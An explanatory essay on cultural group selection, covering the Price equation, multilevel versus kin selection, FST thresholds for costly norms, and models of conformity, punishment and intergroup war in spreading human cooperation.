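# Cultural Group Selection: Which Societies' Norms Survive Competition

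## What does it mean for one society's norms to outcompete another's?

Cultural group selection occurs when norms spread because the groups that hold them outlast, outgrow or absorb other groups, attract their members, or are copied by them. A norm is a standard of behaviour that group members learn from one another and expect one another to follow, such as joining a raid when called or marrying inside the faith. Researchers developed the theory to explain why humans cooperate on a huge scale with non-relatives, which few other animals do. In *Cultural group selection and human cooperation*, Smith (2020) reviewed the case for and against the theory and concluded that cultural groups certainly compete but that the mechanisms in the existing models remain in doubt.

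Charles Darwin described the core of the idea in *The Descent of Man*. In the second edition (1874), he wrote that a high standard of morality gives a man and his children little or no advantage over other men of the same tribe, but gives the tribe an immense advantage over other tribes. A tribe whose members were loyal, obedient, brave and ready to sacrifice themselves "for the common good" would defeat most of its rivals. But Darwin also saw that the bravest men in a tribe go first to the front and die in larger numbers, and that many leave no children. So selection within groups, where some members do better than others, opposes selection between groups, where some groups do better than others.

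Darwin's solution relied mainly on praise and blame. A man who gave his life for glory would rouse the same wish in other men, and might do his tribe more good by that example than by fathering children who inherited his character. The modern theory starts from this claim about learning. Unlike genes, which pass from parents to children, norms can spread to anyone who pays attention. Newcomers keep their genes but often take up the local customs, so cultural differences between groups can survive a good deal of migration.

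Selection can act on such differences only if culture is inherited, so that a group's norms outlive the people who currently hold them, as they often do. Children copy an adult's actions in detail, including steps that contribute nothing to the goal, whereas chimpanzees mostly copy the steps that get the food. Linguists can trace languages to common ancestors thousands of years back, and in a comparison of 277 African societies, those in the same language group tended to have similar family and kinship customs. Punishing people who deviate can keep almost any norm in place, so neighbouring groups may settle on quite different ones.

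### Four channels

A group's norms can gain ground through force, growth, copying or the movement of people.

Darwin was thinking mainly of norms spreading by force. The Comanche, for example, took captives in war, and within one or two generations the captives and their descendants had become Comanche. Norms can also spread through population growth, without any contact between groups. The Hutterites, a communal Anabaptist people of North America, have many children and lose few of them to the outside world, so more people live by Hutterite norms each generation. A society can instead copy another's norms without its people being replaced. German dye companies built the first industrial research laboratories and dominated the world market by 1900, and after the Second World War British and American firms, universities and governments adopted the German way of organising research. Finally,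 people can move to another society and then take up its norms. Large numbers of migrants leave countries where the rule of law is weak for countries where it is stronger, and those who settle come to live by the institutions there.

Proponents of the theory commonly list three processes instead of four. They combine force and growth under "natural selection" of groups, which includes victory in war, faster population growth, the founding of daughter groups and the avoidance of internal collapse. They call copying "selective imitation" and movement "selective migration." Combining force with growth makes sense if the point is that one population replaces another, but it hides the fact that the two favor different traits. A group can grow quickly without being able to fight, or fight well without growing quickly.

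Rebers and Koopmans (2012), in *Altruistic Punishment and Between-Group Competition*, divide competition between groups differently, into growth, copying and direct conflict. They set conflict apart because only it gives reason to expect that people will behave differently when a rival group is present. They tested this with Dutch students in groups of six. Each student had €2 to keep or put into a group account, and every €2 put in paid €0.60 to each of the six members, whether or not they had contributed. In a pilot with 87 participants, 38% and 36% contributed in two versions of the game without a rival, and 70% did when two groups competed for a bonus. The private gain from keeping the money was the same in all three versions. The effect is the one Darwin would have expected, but each version had only about thirty students, and playing for a few euros is very different from fighting a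 tribal war.

### The Price equation

How can a norm lose ground inside every group and still spread? George Price, a chemist and science journalist who turned to evolutionary theory, published an equation in 1970 that makes the bookkeeping exact. Frank (2018), in *The Price Equation Program*, writes it with groups as the units:

Δp̄ = Cov(w, p) + E(w Δp)

Here p is the share of people in a group who have some trait, and p̄ is the share in the whole population. w is a group's relative success, which is its growth factor divided by the average growth factor. Δp is the change in the trait's share inside a group. Cov is the covariance, which measures how far two quantities rise and fall together, and E is an average across groups, weighted by their starting size. The change in the trait's overall share is the sum of two terms. The first is positive when groups with more of the trait tend to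 grow faster, and the second is the average change inside groups, with faster-growing groups counting for more.

After one round, the overall share is the average of w(p + Δp), which equals E(wp) + E(wΔp). Subtracting the old share, p̄, gives the change. Since w averages to 1, E(wp) − p̄ is the covariance of w and p.

Take two villages of 100 people. Some villagers, the contributors, pay into a common fund for defence and irrigation, and the rest do not.

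| | Village A | Village B | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| People at the start | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Contributors at the start | 80% | 20% | 50% |
| Growth factor | 1.4 | 1.1 | 1.25 |
| People afterwards | 140 | 110 | 250 |
| Contributors afterwards | 76% | 18% | 50.48% |

Contributors' share falls in both A and B, because their neighbours benefit from the fund without paying into it, but it rises across the two villages combined. Relative success is 1.4 ÷ 1.25 = 1.12 for A and 1.1 ÷ 1.25 = 0.88 for B. A is 0.12 above the average in relative success and 0.3 above it in its share of contributors, and B is equally far below on both. The between-group term is the covariance, 0.12 × 0.3 = 0.036. The within-group term is the average of 1.12 × (−0.04) and 0.88 × (−0.02), or −0.0312. The two terms add up to +0.0048, which raises the share from 50% to 50.48%. A share that falls in every group but rises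 overall is an example of Simpson's paradox.

If the villages instead start with 60% and 40% contributors and have growth factors of 1.3 and 1.2, their relative success is 1.04 and 0.96, and the between-group term falls to 0.04 × 0.1 = 0.004, a ninth of what it was. If contributors lose three percentage points in each village, their overall share drops from 50% to 47.4%. Contributors still raise a village's growth as much as before, since the growth factor is 1 plus half their share in both cases. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, explains that the covariance equals the slope of success against the trait, multiplied by the variance of the trait. The slope here is 0.4 both times, but the variance between villages falls from 0.09 to 0.01. Cultural FST, the share of all variation that lies between villages, falls from 0.36 to 0.04.

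The gain in the original pair does not last, either. If growth keeps following the same rule, and contributors keep losing a twentieth of their share in A and a tenth in B each round, their overall share levels off near 50.8% in the second and third rounds and is below 50% by the fifth. By then most of the population lives in village A, so selection between villages has little further effect, while contributors continue to lose share inside A. Biologists call this subversion from within. Contributors can persist only if something slows these losses or keeps making villages different from one another.

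That forecast came from the added rules. The equation alone can't be used to forecast anything, because it is an identity that holds for any two generations, whatever happened between them. Critics have compared it to a footballer explaining that his team will win by scoring more goals than its opponents. Gardner accepts the comparison and replies that this is exactly what a child learning football needs to know. In his view, the equation defines selection, and predictions have to come from models with substantive assumptions.

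Under this definition, one society's norms can outcompete another's without any struggle over scarce resources because, as Gardner points out, selection needs only lineages that grow at different rates. Village B grew by a tenth and was not harmed by A, but its share of the population still fell from half to 44%. Also, w does not have to count births. In *Evolution of conditional cooperation under multilevel selection*, groups with higher average payoffs grow by attracting people from other groups, and the same equation applies. When norms spread by copying, w can count the people who learned a norm from a group, wherever they live.

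### Two ways of keeping the accounts

The multilevel approach splits selection into a part within groups and a part between them. Many biologists prefer kin selection, which follows individuals and their relatives. Its central result is the rule W. D. Hamilton published in 1964, under which a helpful behaviour spreads when rb > c. Here c is the cost to the helper, b is the benefit to the recipient, and r, relatedness, measures how much more likely than chance the recipient is to carry the same trait. A high r usually comes from family ties, but it can come from anything that makes carriers of a trait interact more with each other, and r can be measured for norms as well as genes.

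The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Biological Altruism* uses a small game to show why it matters who meets whom. Two altruists who meet get 11 offspring each, and two selfish individuals get 5 each. When an altruist meets a selfish individual, the altruist gets none and the selfish one gets 20. In a population that is half altruists, random pairing gives altruists an average of 5.5 offspring and selfish individuals 12.5. If everyone meets only their own kind, altruists get 11 and selfish individuals get 5. Altruists in this population do better on average when individuals meet their own kind more than ten times in thirteen.

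In simple cases, adding up selection between and within groups gives the same answer as Hamilton's rule. *Mate limitation and sex ratio evolution* gives the between-group part as (b − c)r and the within-group part as −c(1 − r), which sum to br − c, the expression in Hamilton's rule. With b = 3, c = 1 and r = 0.5, selection between groups contributes +1 and selection within them −0.5, and the total, +0.5, matches br − c. Gardner thinks the two approaches always agree and that the long dispute between their supporters was "largely over nothing".

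Researchers broadly agree only about additive cases, where the cost and benefit of helping do not depend on what the other party does. The encyclopedia's game is not additive. Cooperating lowers a player's payoff by 9 against an altruist (11 instead of 20) and by 5 against a selfish partner (0 instead of 5), so no single cost c describes it. Much cooperation under norms is also non-additive. For example, a raid with too few men fails, and a law that hardly anyone enforces is worth little.

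van Veelen (2025), in *The general version of Hamilton’s rule*, showed what can go wrong. In an artificial population, success rose with the square of a trait and had no straight-line component at all. Applied to these data, the standard form of Price's equation, which fits a straight line, still balanced perfectly, as an identity must, and it gave a straight-line effect of 0.984 where the true value was zero. Van Veelen's remedy is a family of equations with extra terms, from which the researcher picks the one that suits the case. As Allen (2025), in *Embracing the complexity of cooperation*, notes, the new rules do not predict the outcome of selection any more than the old one did; they describe it with numbers that mean something. Gardner's defence is that the straight line always gives the correct amount of selection in the generation at hand, however badly it fits. That is true, and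 it does not meet van Veelen's complaint, which is that the fitted numbers will change as soon as the make-up of the population does.

The wider literature tends to give a qualified answer. *Beyond formal equivalence* (Martins and Nomura, 2026) reviewed 94 studies, 68 of which discussed whether the two approaches are equivalent. Twelve affirmed equivalence without qualification, three rejected it, 39 held that it depends on the case, and 14 accepted that the mathematics matches but held that the explanations differ. One researcher did all the coding, so the exact counts are somewhat uncertain. Smith considers the dispute to have no direct bearing on whether cultural group selection explains human cooperation, which seems right for the theory's main claims.

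A positive between-group term does not show that groups made any difference. Suppose that people who boil their water live longer, whatever their neighbours do. A village with many water-boilers will grow faster than a village with few, so the between-group term will be positive, even though each person benefits only from boiling their own water. A review of Samir Okasha's book *Evolution and the Levels of Selection* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews reports that Okasha resists reading the term as group selection for this sort of reason. The common fund in villages A and B is different because everyone there benefits from other people's payments, but we know that from the description of the villages and could not work it out from the equation.

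### Who counts as an altruist

In ordinary speech, an altruist is someone who intends to help others. Biologists consider only the effect on reproduction, so a sterile worker ant counts as an altruist. They use two definitions, and confusing them has caused much trouble. Kin selection theorists call a behaviour altruistic if it lowers the individual's lifetime reproductive success, while multilevel selection theorists require only that it lower the individual's success relative to other members of its group.

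The Dutch students' game shows the difference if money stands in for offspring. A student who put in €2 got €0.60 of it back, leaving her €1.40 poorer than if she had kept it, which is altruism under both definitions. If each €2 instead paid every member €2.50, she would gain €0.50 by contributing, but her five companions would each gain €2.50 from her contribution. Multilevel theorists call this weak altruism, while kin selection theorists do not call it altruism at all. Smith explains that the distinction matters because weak altruism can spread even when groups form at random, whereas strict altruism spreads only if altruists end up together more often than they would by chance.

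Darwin's brave man may or may not be an altruist in the strict sense. If defeat means massacre and the war party is a dozen men, he may improve his own chances of survival by fighting, as well as everyone else's. In an army of thousands, his presence changes almost nothing, but he still bears the full risk of fighting. If the tribe beats or shames men who stay at home, going to war may be better for him than staying. Norms often work through this kind of punishment, so we can explain how they spread without assuming that the people who follow them are altruists in the strict sense.

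### Surviving and being good

Darwin argued that because tribes have always supplanted other tribes, and morality helps them do it, the standard of morality would tend to rise everywhere. The argument works only if the qualities that help a tribe win are the moral ones, and his own list of those qualities gives some reason to doubt that they are. Patriotism, fidelity and courage can all serve an unprovoked attack on the neighbours. Obedience, which Darwin valued because he thought any government was better than none, serves a cruel chief as well as a kind one.

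In *Evolution and Ethics* (1894), Thomas Henry Huxley objected to treating the fittest as the best. He argued that what is fittest depends on the conditions, and that if the northern hemisphere froze again, the fittest plants might be lichens. He added that the thief and the murderer follow nature as much as the philanthropist does. Huxley also held that ethical conduct is in all respects opposed to what succeeds in the struggle for existence. The villages are a counterexample, since people who contributed to their neighbours' defence became more common, at least for a few rounds. A norm that survives can also be good, but whether it is depends on the norm and on how it spreads, and has to be argued separately. A custom of feeding the hungry and a custom of killing the men of the next valley can both raise w, and they enter the equation in the same way.

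## When does selection between groups overcome selection within them?

The share of contributors rose across villages A and B combined while falling within each, and the overall gain faded within a few rounds. A norm can keep spreading despite such losses within groups if the groups that hold it stay very different from the rest and benefit greatly from it. It can also spread if the losses stop because the norm benefits its followers once most of their neighbours hold it too. Robert Boyd, an anthropologist, and Peter Richerson, an environmental scientist, built the first models of cultural group selection, and they have relied mostly on norms that benefit their followers once widespread. Much of the argument about their theory concerns how common such norms are.

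### Why genes seldom divide groups

In most large groups of animals, neighbouring groups are genetically much alike. Some of the young leave the group they were born in and breed elsewhere, and their genes make the groups more similar. Chance works the other way, because in a small group some family lines die out by luck. In the simplest model the two forces balance when the share of genetic variation that lies between groups is

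FST = (1 − m)² / [1 + m(2 − m)(n − 1)]

where n is the size of each group and m is the share of its members who arrive from elsewhere each generation. With m at 2%, FST is about 0.20 for groups of 100, 0.024 for groups of 1,000 and 0.0024 for groups of 10,000.

If the trait is altruistic, selection within every group favours selfish individuals, which makes the groups still more alike. In *Cultural Evolution of Human Cooperation*, Richerson, Boyd and Henrich (2002) concluded that genetic differences between groups of non-relatives are hard to maintain unless migration is very low or some powerful force keeps recreating them. *Group Selection*, a University of Maryland bibliography, includes a model of emigration in which a gene for altruism spreads only if the ratio of its benefit to its cost exceeds roughly the number of people in the group. In a band of thirty, the benefit would have to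 be about thirty times the cost, which is imaginable, but in a tribe of 3,000 it would have to be thousands of times the cost.

### What keeps cultural groups different

Several features of social life push migrants, and especially their children, to take up the local norms.

Conformist learning is a disposition to adopt the most common local behaviour more often than its frequency alone would predict. If three-quarters of a person's neighbours share a habit, someone who copies one of them at random has a three-quarters chance of picking it up, and a conformist learner has a higher chance. In the simplest formula, which Boyd and Richerson introduced in 1985, conformity changes the share p of people who hold a norm by Dp(1 − p)(2p − 1) each round, where D is the strength of the bias. The share grows when p is above one half and shrinks when it is below.

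If people who follow the norm do worse than their neighbours, those who copy more successful neighbours tend to drop it, at a rate of sp(1 − p). The norm then spreads only when D(2p − 1) is greater than s. With D = 0.4 and s = 0.1, it dies out if its share starts below 62.5% and spreads if it starts above that, even though its followers do worse than their neighbours throughout. If, because of migration, 2% of the people villagers copy are outsiders who never follow the norm, it can hold steady at about 91%. If 5% are outsiders, it disappears whatever its starting share.

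It is uncertain whether people are conformist enough for this. *Why humans might help strangers*, a critical review, points to evolutionary models in which non-conformists displace conformists. Boyd, Richerson and Henrich (2011), in *Rapid cultural adaptation can facilitate the evolution of large-scale cooperation*, cite other models in which natural selection favours conformity, for example where environments vary or learners make many mistakes, and experiments that found a conformist bias in people. In laboratory studies, mostly with students, people tend to copy the successful when they can see how well others are doing, and follow the majority when they cannot. If that holds outside the laboratory, conformity will be weakest where people can easily see that following a norm leaves them worse off.

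Coordination can maintain differences between groups without any psychological bias. When the best action depends on what others do, as with a language or a rule for dividing an inheritance, a person who deviates alone does badly whichever convention the group has. Two villages in identical surroundings can therefore settle on different conventions and keep them.

Punishment widens the range of norms that can last. In Boyd and Richerson's 1992 model, people first choose whether to comply with a norm and then whether to punish others. Once most members punish both those who break the norm and those who fail to punish, complying is in each member's interest, even if the norm benefits no one. If the fine for neglecting a custom is 6, people will follow it at a cost of 5, whether it requires them to repair the dyke or bans a harmless food. Among the Turkana, livestock herders in northern Kenya,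 men beat and fine age mates who show cowardice on a cattle raid, as Handley and Mathew (2020) note in *Human large-scale cooperation as a product of competition between cultural groups*.

But punishing others also hurts the punisher, so people who comply but leave the punishing to others do better. Henrich and Boyd (2001), in *Why people punish defectors*, argued that even a weak tendency to follow the majority can outweigh this advantage. When nearly everyone complies, punishers seldom have to act, so those who leave it to others gain very little. Recent experiments suggest that groups can also hand down the habit of punishing together. Baum and Richerson (2025), in *Cultural evolution in the laboratory*, ran series of ten-student groups in which punishing a free-rider worked only if enough players joined in. Each group passed on written advice or some of its members to the next, and over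 successive groups the students learned to coordinate their punishment.

Dialect, dress and other markers help preserve these differences. Because norms are often hard to observe, learners are more likely to pick up what locals expect if they attend to people with the local accent. This makes them less likely to imitate newcomers with a foreign accent. Complicated institutions are hard to copy because even insiders understand only their own part of them. The border between Romance and Germanic languages still runs roughly where the Roman advance stopped two thousand years ago, although huge numbers of people have crossed it since. Within Switzerland, economists have found differences in economic behaviour between the two sides of this border and attribute them to norms.

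### Competition between stable norms

Suppose that a village can settle on either of two norms, called 0 and 1, and that each pays better than the other when most people hold it. Boyd, Richerson and Henrich give the payoffs as

norm 0: 1 + gx
norm 1: 1 + s(x − x̃) + gx

Here x is the share of villagers who hold norm 1, and g is the benefit that norm 1 brings to everyone in the village. Norm 1's payoff minus norm 0's is s(x − x̃), so norm 1 has the higher payoff when its share is above the tipping point x̃, and norm 0 does when it is below. The benefit g drops out of this difference, so it gives no one a reason to switch. A village can therefore remain at norm 0 indefinitely even if everyone in it would be better off at norm 1.

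In 1990 Boyd and Richerson showed that competition between groups can choose between such norms, a process called equilibrium selection. The 2011 paper simulates this process with 50 groups of 1,000 people. At the start, everyone in one group holds norm 1 and nobody in the other groups does. People tend to copy those with higher payoffs, and 2% of the people they copy belong to other groups. A group in which nobody holds norm 1 has a 1.5% chance of dying out each year, and the chance falls to zero as the norm becomes universal. People from a single surviving group then resettle the empty land. Over 500 simulated years norm 1 spread, while FST settled at about 0.8. The researchers chose the extinction rate to roughly match what is known of tribal societies.

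The model works only if adaptation inside groups is fast relative to migration. Newcomers and people with foreign ideas must come round to the local norm before enough of them arrive to tip the village. It also matters that settlers come from one group, because a mixture from several might start below the tipping point. And groups must die out, divide or conquer each other. When Boyd and colleagues considered a version in which they did not, and people copied strangers from anywhere, the better norm stayed where it began. The learning that protected it at home also kept it out of every other village, however well the first one did. (In 2002 Boyd and Richerson had already shown that a better norm can spread by copying if people look mainly to a few neighbouring groups.)

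Some group has to reach the better norm first, and the theory relies on accidents for this. In a small village, chance alone can push the norm past its tipping point. People may also pick up the norm while copying something else. Boyd and colleagues imagine a lakeside village where a change in the weather makes a few low-status fishermen the main providers of food. Others copy them to learn fishing and pick up their cooperative habits too. Or a whole society may learn the same lesson at once from a shock, as Japan seems to have turned from militarism towards pacifism after its defeat in 1945. If the battles of the Coral Sea and Midway had gone the other way, the Japanese might have learned that militarism works.

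In this model, selection between groups determines which norms prevail among those that selection within groups would leave in place, so it never has to overcome selection within groups.

### How different are human groups?

Many costly norms do not enforce themselves, and for those the size of the differences between groups is critical. The Price equation turns cultural FST into a condition for them to spread. With FST standing in for relatedness, selection between groups adds (b − c)FST and selection within them takes away c(1 − FST), so a helping norm with benefit b and cost c spreads when

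(b − c)/c > (1 − FST)/FST

The left-hand side is the net gain to the group for each unit of cost to the individual. In the first pair of villages, FST was 0.36, so this ratio had to exceed 1.8, and it was about 2.05. When the villages began at 60% and 40% contributors, FST was 0.04, so the ratio had to exceed 24, but it was 3.2.

Adrian Bell, Peter Richerson and Richard McElreath used this condition in 2009 to compare culture with genes. They used answers to the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs and attitudes, to estimate an average cultural FST of about 0.08 between neighbouring countries. The genetic FST was about 0.005. A norm therefore needs a net group benefit 11.5 times its individual cost, whereas a gene needs a benefit 199 times its cost. Boyd and colleagues treat the cultural FST as a lower bound.

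How much norms differ depends a good deal on the kind of group. Handley and Mathew asked 759 herders from four ethnic groups in Kenya about 49 norms, including ones on raiding, crime and family life.

| Groups compared | FST | Net group benefit needed per unit of individual cost |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbouring countries, genes | 0.005 | 199 |
| Neighbouring countries, culture | 0.08 | 11.5 |
| Clans and territorial sections within Kenyan ethnic groups, culture | 0.002 to 0.058 | 499 to 16 |
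| Kenyan ethnic groups, culture | 0.087 to 0.215 | 10.5 to 3.7 |

On these numbers, competition between ethnic groups could support norms that require much more individual sacrifice than competition between clans could. But ethnic groups within modern states often differ much less in their values. In World Values Survey data, only 1–2% of the variation in norms lies between ethnic groups of the same country, which puts the threshold between 49 and 99.

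Handley and Mathew also tested whether people cooperate more readily with members of culturally similar groups. They read out 16 short stories in which a character could help or harm a stranger from another clan or ethnic group, and asked what the character should do. When the FST between the two groups rose from 0.05 to 0.15, the predicted chance that a respondent would favour cooperating fell by nearly half. Differences in raiding norms predicted the answers best, as expected if warfare is the main form of selection between groups. But groups that live closer together are also more culturally similar. Distance and FST had a correlation of 0.93, so their effects are hard to separate. Peoples who trade, intermarry and make peace may also come to share norms as a result. The Rendille, a small and militarily weak people, were an exception. They were readier to help the stronger Samburu than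 to help another Rendille clan, perhaps because their elders had decided that the friendship was necessary.

The threshold assumes a constant cost and benefit, and an FST averaged over dozens of survey answers may be a poor guide to the one norm that matters in a war or a famine. The threshold also describes only a single round of selection. If nothing restores the differences between groups, each round may reduce them.

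### When culture makes helping rarer

In *Cultural Transmission Can Inhibit the Evolution of Altruistic Helping*, Lehmann, Feldman and Foster (2008) challenged the idea that culture generally makes cooperation easier. They started from a known result about genes. When groups have a fixed size and few members leave, helpers mostly benefit their relatives, but the relatives' extra offspring then compete with the helpers' own. In the standard model the two effects cancel exactly, so altruistic helping does not evolve.

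Culture can break this tie in favour of helping. Suppose that helping affects how many children people have, and that after growing up each person copies a single village teacher with probability t, and otherwise copies a random member of the group. In very large groups a helping norm with cost C and total benefit B spreads when

C/B < m(2 − m)t² / [1 − (1 − m)²t²]

With 10% migration, a benefit of 2.2 times the cost is enough if t is 0.9, but it has to be nearly 17 times the cost if t is 0.5. The teacher makes the group uniform, so helpers mostly help other helpers.

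If the norm instead has no effect on births and spreads only because people copy those who are doing well, Lehmann and colleagues found that costly helping cannot spread, however large its benefit, but harming one's neighbours can. Someone who helps her neighbours makes them look successful, so people copy them instead of her. Migration relieves this competition less than it does for genes. An emigrant takes her future children with her, but a norm that a stranger copies also remains in the group it came from. The weight on local competition in the equations is therefore 1 − m rather than (1 − m)², or 0.90 rather than 0.81 when the migration rate m is 10%.

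Boyd and colleagues replied that they had never claimed that every kind of cultural learning favours cooperation. They mainly objected that in Lehmann's models copying the successful is weak compared with the flow of ideas between groups, so only chance keeps groups different. They simulated both weak and strong copying in 500 groups of 100 people, with half the groups starting with each of two norms that were most beneficial when common. With weak copying, FST fell to about 0.2, the value that chance alone would maintain. When they made copying fifty times stronger, FST stayed near 0.8, because most groups kept almost wholly to one norm or the other. Group size hardly mattered when copying was strong, whereas with weak copying FST falls towards zero as groups get larger.

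The same difference in assumptions explains two disagreements. Lehmann and Feldman found that conformity makes it harder for rare altruists to spread, but in their model the whole population mixes every generation, so a group that happens to have many altruists breaks up before it can benefit. Lehmann's group also conjectured that punishment evolves only when people inherit it together with cooperation. Boyd and colleagues reran their 2003 simulation of group conflict with each person learning whether to cooperate from one person and whether to punish from another. About 90% still cooperated and 40% punished when copying was strong, but only 30% cooperated and hardly anyone punished when it was weak.

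Field evidence favours strong learning in large groups. Lehmann and his colleagues could explain differences between large groups by assuming that everyone copies a few leaders, but about four million Kamba in East Africa share a language and many beliefs, which they can't all have learned from a handful of people. In a Fijian village of 210 people, researchers asked residents whom they would go to for advice on fishing, yams and medicinal plants. The chance that two villagers would learn from the same person was only 3–5%, not far above their average genetic relatedness of 1.8%. Boyd and colleagues accept that their opponents' models may suit smaller units, such as the bands and villages inside an ethnic group, or a time before people had self-enforcing norms.

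However, their evidence that learning is fast comes largely from the spread of new practices and technologies. A farmer who adopts better seed benefits at once, so such cases are weak evidence of how quickly people take on a burdensome duty to their neighbours. The reply also applies only to norms that benefit their followers when common. Where people always do better by deviating, and neither punishment nor conformity stops them, copying successful people spreads the deviation, and Lehmann's result still holds.

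### When the neighbours cooperate too

Models of group selection usually let every group compete equally with every other. Real groups mostly compete with their neighbours, who are often similar to them because people move between groups and groups split. In *The cancellation effect at the group level*, Akdeniz and van Veelen (2020) examined what difference this makes by modelling groups of cooperators and defectors arranged in a circle. Defectors reproduce faster within a group, groups with more cooperators are more likely to copy themselves, and neighbouring groups occasionally exchange members. In one version the copy can replace any group, and in the other it nearly always replaces a neighbour.

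Let r₀ be the relatedness of two members of the same group and r₁ that of members of neighbouring groups, both measured against the whole population. If an individual is equally likely to die from competition within and between groups, and there are many groups, cooperation spreads when

b/c > (1 − r₀)/r₀ with global competition
b/c > (1 − r₀)/(r₀ − r₁) with local competition

Here b is the effect of cooperation on the group's success, as in the net benefit above. The global condition is the familiar FST threshold with r₀ in place of FST, which gives 11.5 for r₀ = 0.08. The local threshold is higher because cooperative groups lose much of their advantage when they compete with other cooperative groups. For the same r₀, it is 23 if neighbours are half as closely related as group members (r₁ = 0.04) and 92 if r₁ = 0.07.

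The effect is smaller than these figures suggest, because local competition also raises r₀ somewhat. But Akdeniz and van Veelen proved that under weak selection the local threshold is always higher when there are more than three groups, and their simulations with stronger selection showed a gap too. The gap disappears as migration becomes extremely rare, since almost every group is then all cooperators or all defectors. They argue that the usual FST estimates, including those of Bell and colleagues, make group selection look easier than it is. The bias should be worst for region-wide figures. An FST measured between two neighbouring countries, as in the 2009 comparison, already leaves out what the neighbours have in common.

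Neighbouring countries' values may also be growing more alike. According to Scimex's *Are the world's cultures growing apart?*, an analysis of World Values Survey answers from 76 countries over some 40 years found that values diverged worldwide but converged within regions. If states compete mainly with others in their region, this convergence would leave fewer differences in values for selection between them to act on.

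### How strong must group competition be?

The FST condition takes the differences between groups as given, but they change as groups compete. The mathematician Daniel Cooney and several co-authors have worked on models that track the whole distribution of groups over time. The most recent paper, *Steady-State and Dynamical Behavior of a PDE Model of Multilevel Selection* (Alexiou and Cooney, 2025), considers very many large groups, each with some share x of cooperators. Within a group, defectors multiply at the cooperators' expense. Occasionally two groups meet in a contest, and the winner replaces the loser with a copy of itself. The parameter λ is the rate of these contests relative to the strength of selection between individuals.

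When defectors do better in every group, cooperation survives only if λ is above a threshold, which works out as

λ* = θπ(1) / [ρ(1,0) − ρ(0,1)]

In the numerator, π(1) is the advantage of a defector in a group where everyone else cooperates. In the denominator, ρ(1,0) is the chance that a group of cooperators beats a group of defectors, and ρ(0,1) is the chance that it loses. θ is 1 if every share of cooperators is equally common at the start, and higher if nearly all-cooperator groups are rarer.

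For a defector's advantage of 0.1 and θ = 1, the threshold is 0.1 if cooperators always win their contests. If they win three in four, the denominator halves and the threshold doubles to 0.2. If nearly all-cooperator groups are also scarcer, with θ = 2, it doubles again to 0.4. The relevant advantage is the one a defector has in a fully cooperative group, and the starting distribution matters as much as that advantage does. If no group begins close to full cooperation, even very frequent contests won't preserve cooperation, because the model has no other source of such groups.

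Alexiou and Cooney proved that defectors take over when contests between groups are rare enough. They conjectured the exact threshold, and their simulations support it. In some games a group does best with a few defectors, but in the simulations even extremely frequent contests raised the population's success only to that of an all-cooperator group.

The threshold disappears when cooperation sustains itself. The standard example is the stag hunt, a game in which hunters who work together catch a stag and a hunter who goes alone catches only a hare. Each hunter does best to join the hunt if the others join, and to go after hares if they don't. Alexiou and Cooney proved that with any positive rate of contests, the population ends up all cooperators. They present this as a counterpart to Boyd and Richerson's 1990 result. Alexiou and Cooney's proof concerns the long run, with no migration and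 unlimited numbers of groups, so it doesn't show that a better norm will spread within any particular number of centuries, or that it will survive a large influx of people who hold a different one.

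## What does war between small groups favour?

A group that loses a war can lose its land, its young people and its independence within a season, and often its norms as well. Theorists have worked out how war spreads norms in particular detail for bands and tribes without a government. The economist Samuel Bowles helped to build the three best-known models. All three start from Darwin's idea that groups with more people willing to make sacrifices win more often. They must also account for the difficulty Darwin saw, that such people do worse than others in their own group. Punishment protects them in one model and food sharing in another. In the third, hostility to outsiders keeps wars frequent enough to reward them.

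### Contributors, defectors and punishers

In 2003 Robert Boyd, Herbert Gintis, Bowles and Peter Richerson published a simulation of 128 groups. *Model 11*, an online tutorial, reconstructs it step by step. Everyone starts each round with a payoff of 1. Contributors give up 0.2 to help the group in war, and defectors give up nothing. Punishers also contribute, then punish the defectors. In a group of n people, each punisher lowers each defector's payoff by 0.8/n and loses 0.2/n doing so. Contributors and punishers fail to contribute by mistake 2% of the time, and punishers punish those lapses too.

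Then each person looks at one other, who belongs to a different group only 1% of the time, and is more likely to copy that person's type the better that person is doing. Next the groups pair off at random, and 1.5% of the pairs fight. A group's chance of winning is one half plus half the amount by which the other group's share of defectors exceeds its own. A group with no defectors always beats a group made up entirely of defectors, and beats a group that is half defectors three times in four. A copy of the winning group replaces the losing one. Finally, 1% of people change type at random. The simulation begins with one group of punishers and 127 groups of defectors.

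| Conditions in the reconstruction | Share of people cooperating |
|---|---|
| Groups of 4 | 84% |
| Groups of 32 | 70% |
| Groups of 32, no punishment | 10% |
| Groups of 32, no war | 16% |
| Groups of 32, 5% of contacts with other groups | 42% |

Each figure comes from a single run of 2,000 rounds, but the original results, averaged over ten runs with groups of up to 256, show the same pattern. Without punishment, war sustains cooperation only in quite small groups, and cooperation has nearly disappeared in groups of 32. With punishment, cooperation declines slowly as groups grow, and when 3% of pairs fight in each round, it holds up even in groups of 64, the largest size in the reconstruction.

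Punishment makes this difference because it deters defectors and, as Henrich and Boyd argued, punishers lose little by it once nearly everyone complies. A lone defector among 31 contributors saves 0.2 a round and does better than all of them, but among 31 punishers the same defector would also lose 0.775 in fines. When the only lapses are the 2% that happen by mistake, fining takes about 0.004 a round from a punisher's payoff, a fiftieth of what contributing takes. Occasional wars can make up for a disadvantage that small, but not for the 0.2 that contributors lose relative to defectors.

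Fines deter defection only if punishers make up more than about a quarter of the group, so the simulation has to start with a group of punishers. Boyd, Gintis and Bowles (2010), in *Coordinated Punishment of Defectors Sustains Cooperation and Can Proliferate When Rare*, removed this requirement by having people punish free-riders together, and only when doing so is worthwhile. Krasnow, Delton and colleagues (2015), in *Group Cooperation without Group Selection*, argue that modest punishment can sustain substantial cooperation without selection between groups. If they are right, war is not needed to explain why people punish, though it could still determine which enforced norms spread.

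### How much sacrifice can war support?

Bowles asked how costly altruism could be and still spread through war when nobody punishes. He treated altruism as a genetic trait because groups differ less in their genes than in their norms, which makes genes the harder case. The same equations hold for a norm that children learn only from their parents.

Bowles (2006), in *Group Competition, Reproductive Leveling, and the Evolution of Human Altruism*, assumed that the land is full, so a group can grow only by taking territory. In each generation it has a chance k of a decisive contest, in which the loser vanishes and the winner doubles. In large groups, an altruistic trait spreads if its cost, as a share of average reproductive success, is below

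c* = 2ka × FST / [(1 − FST)(1 − t)]

Here, a is how steeply the chance of winning rises with the share of altruists. If a is ½, ten more altruists per hundred people raise that chance by five percentage points. FST is the genetic figure, and t is the share of each person's gains that the group pools.

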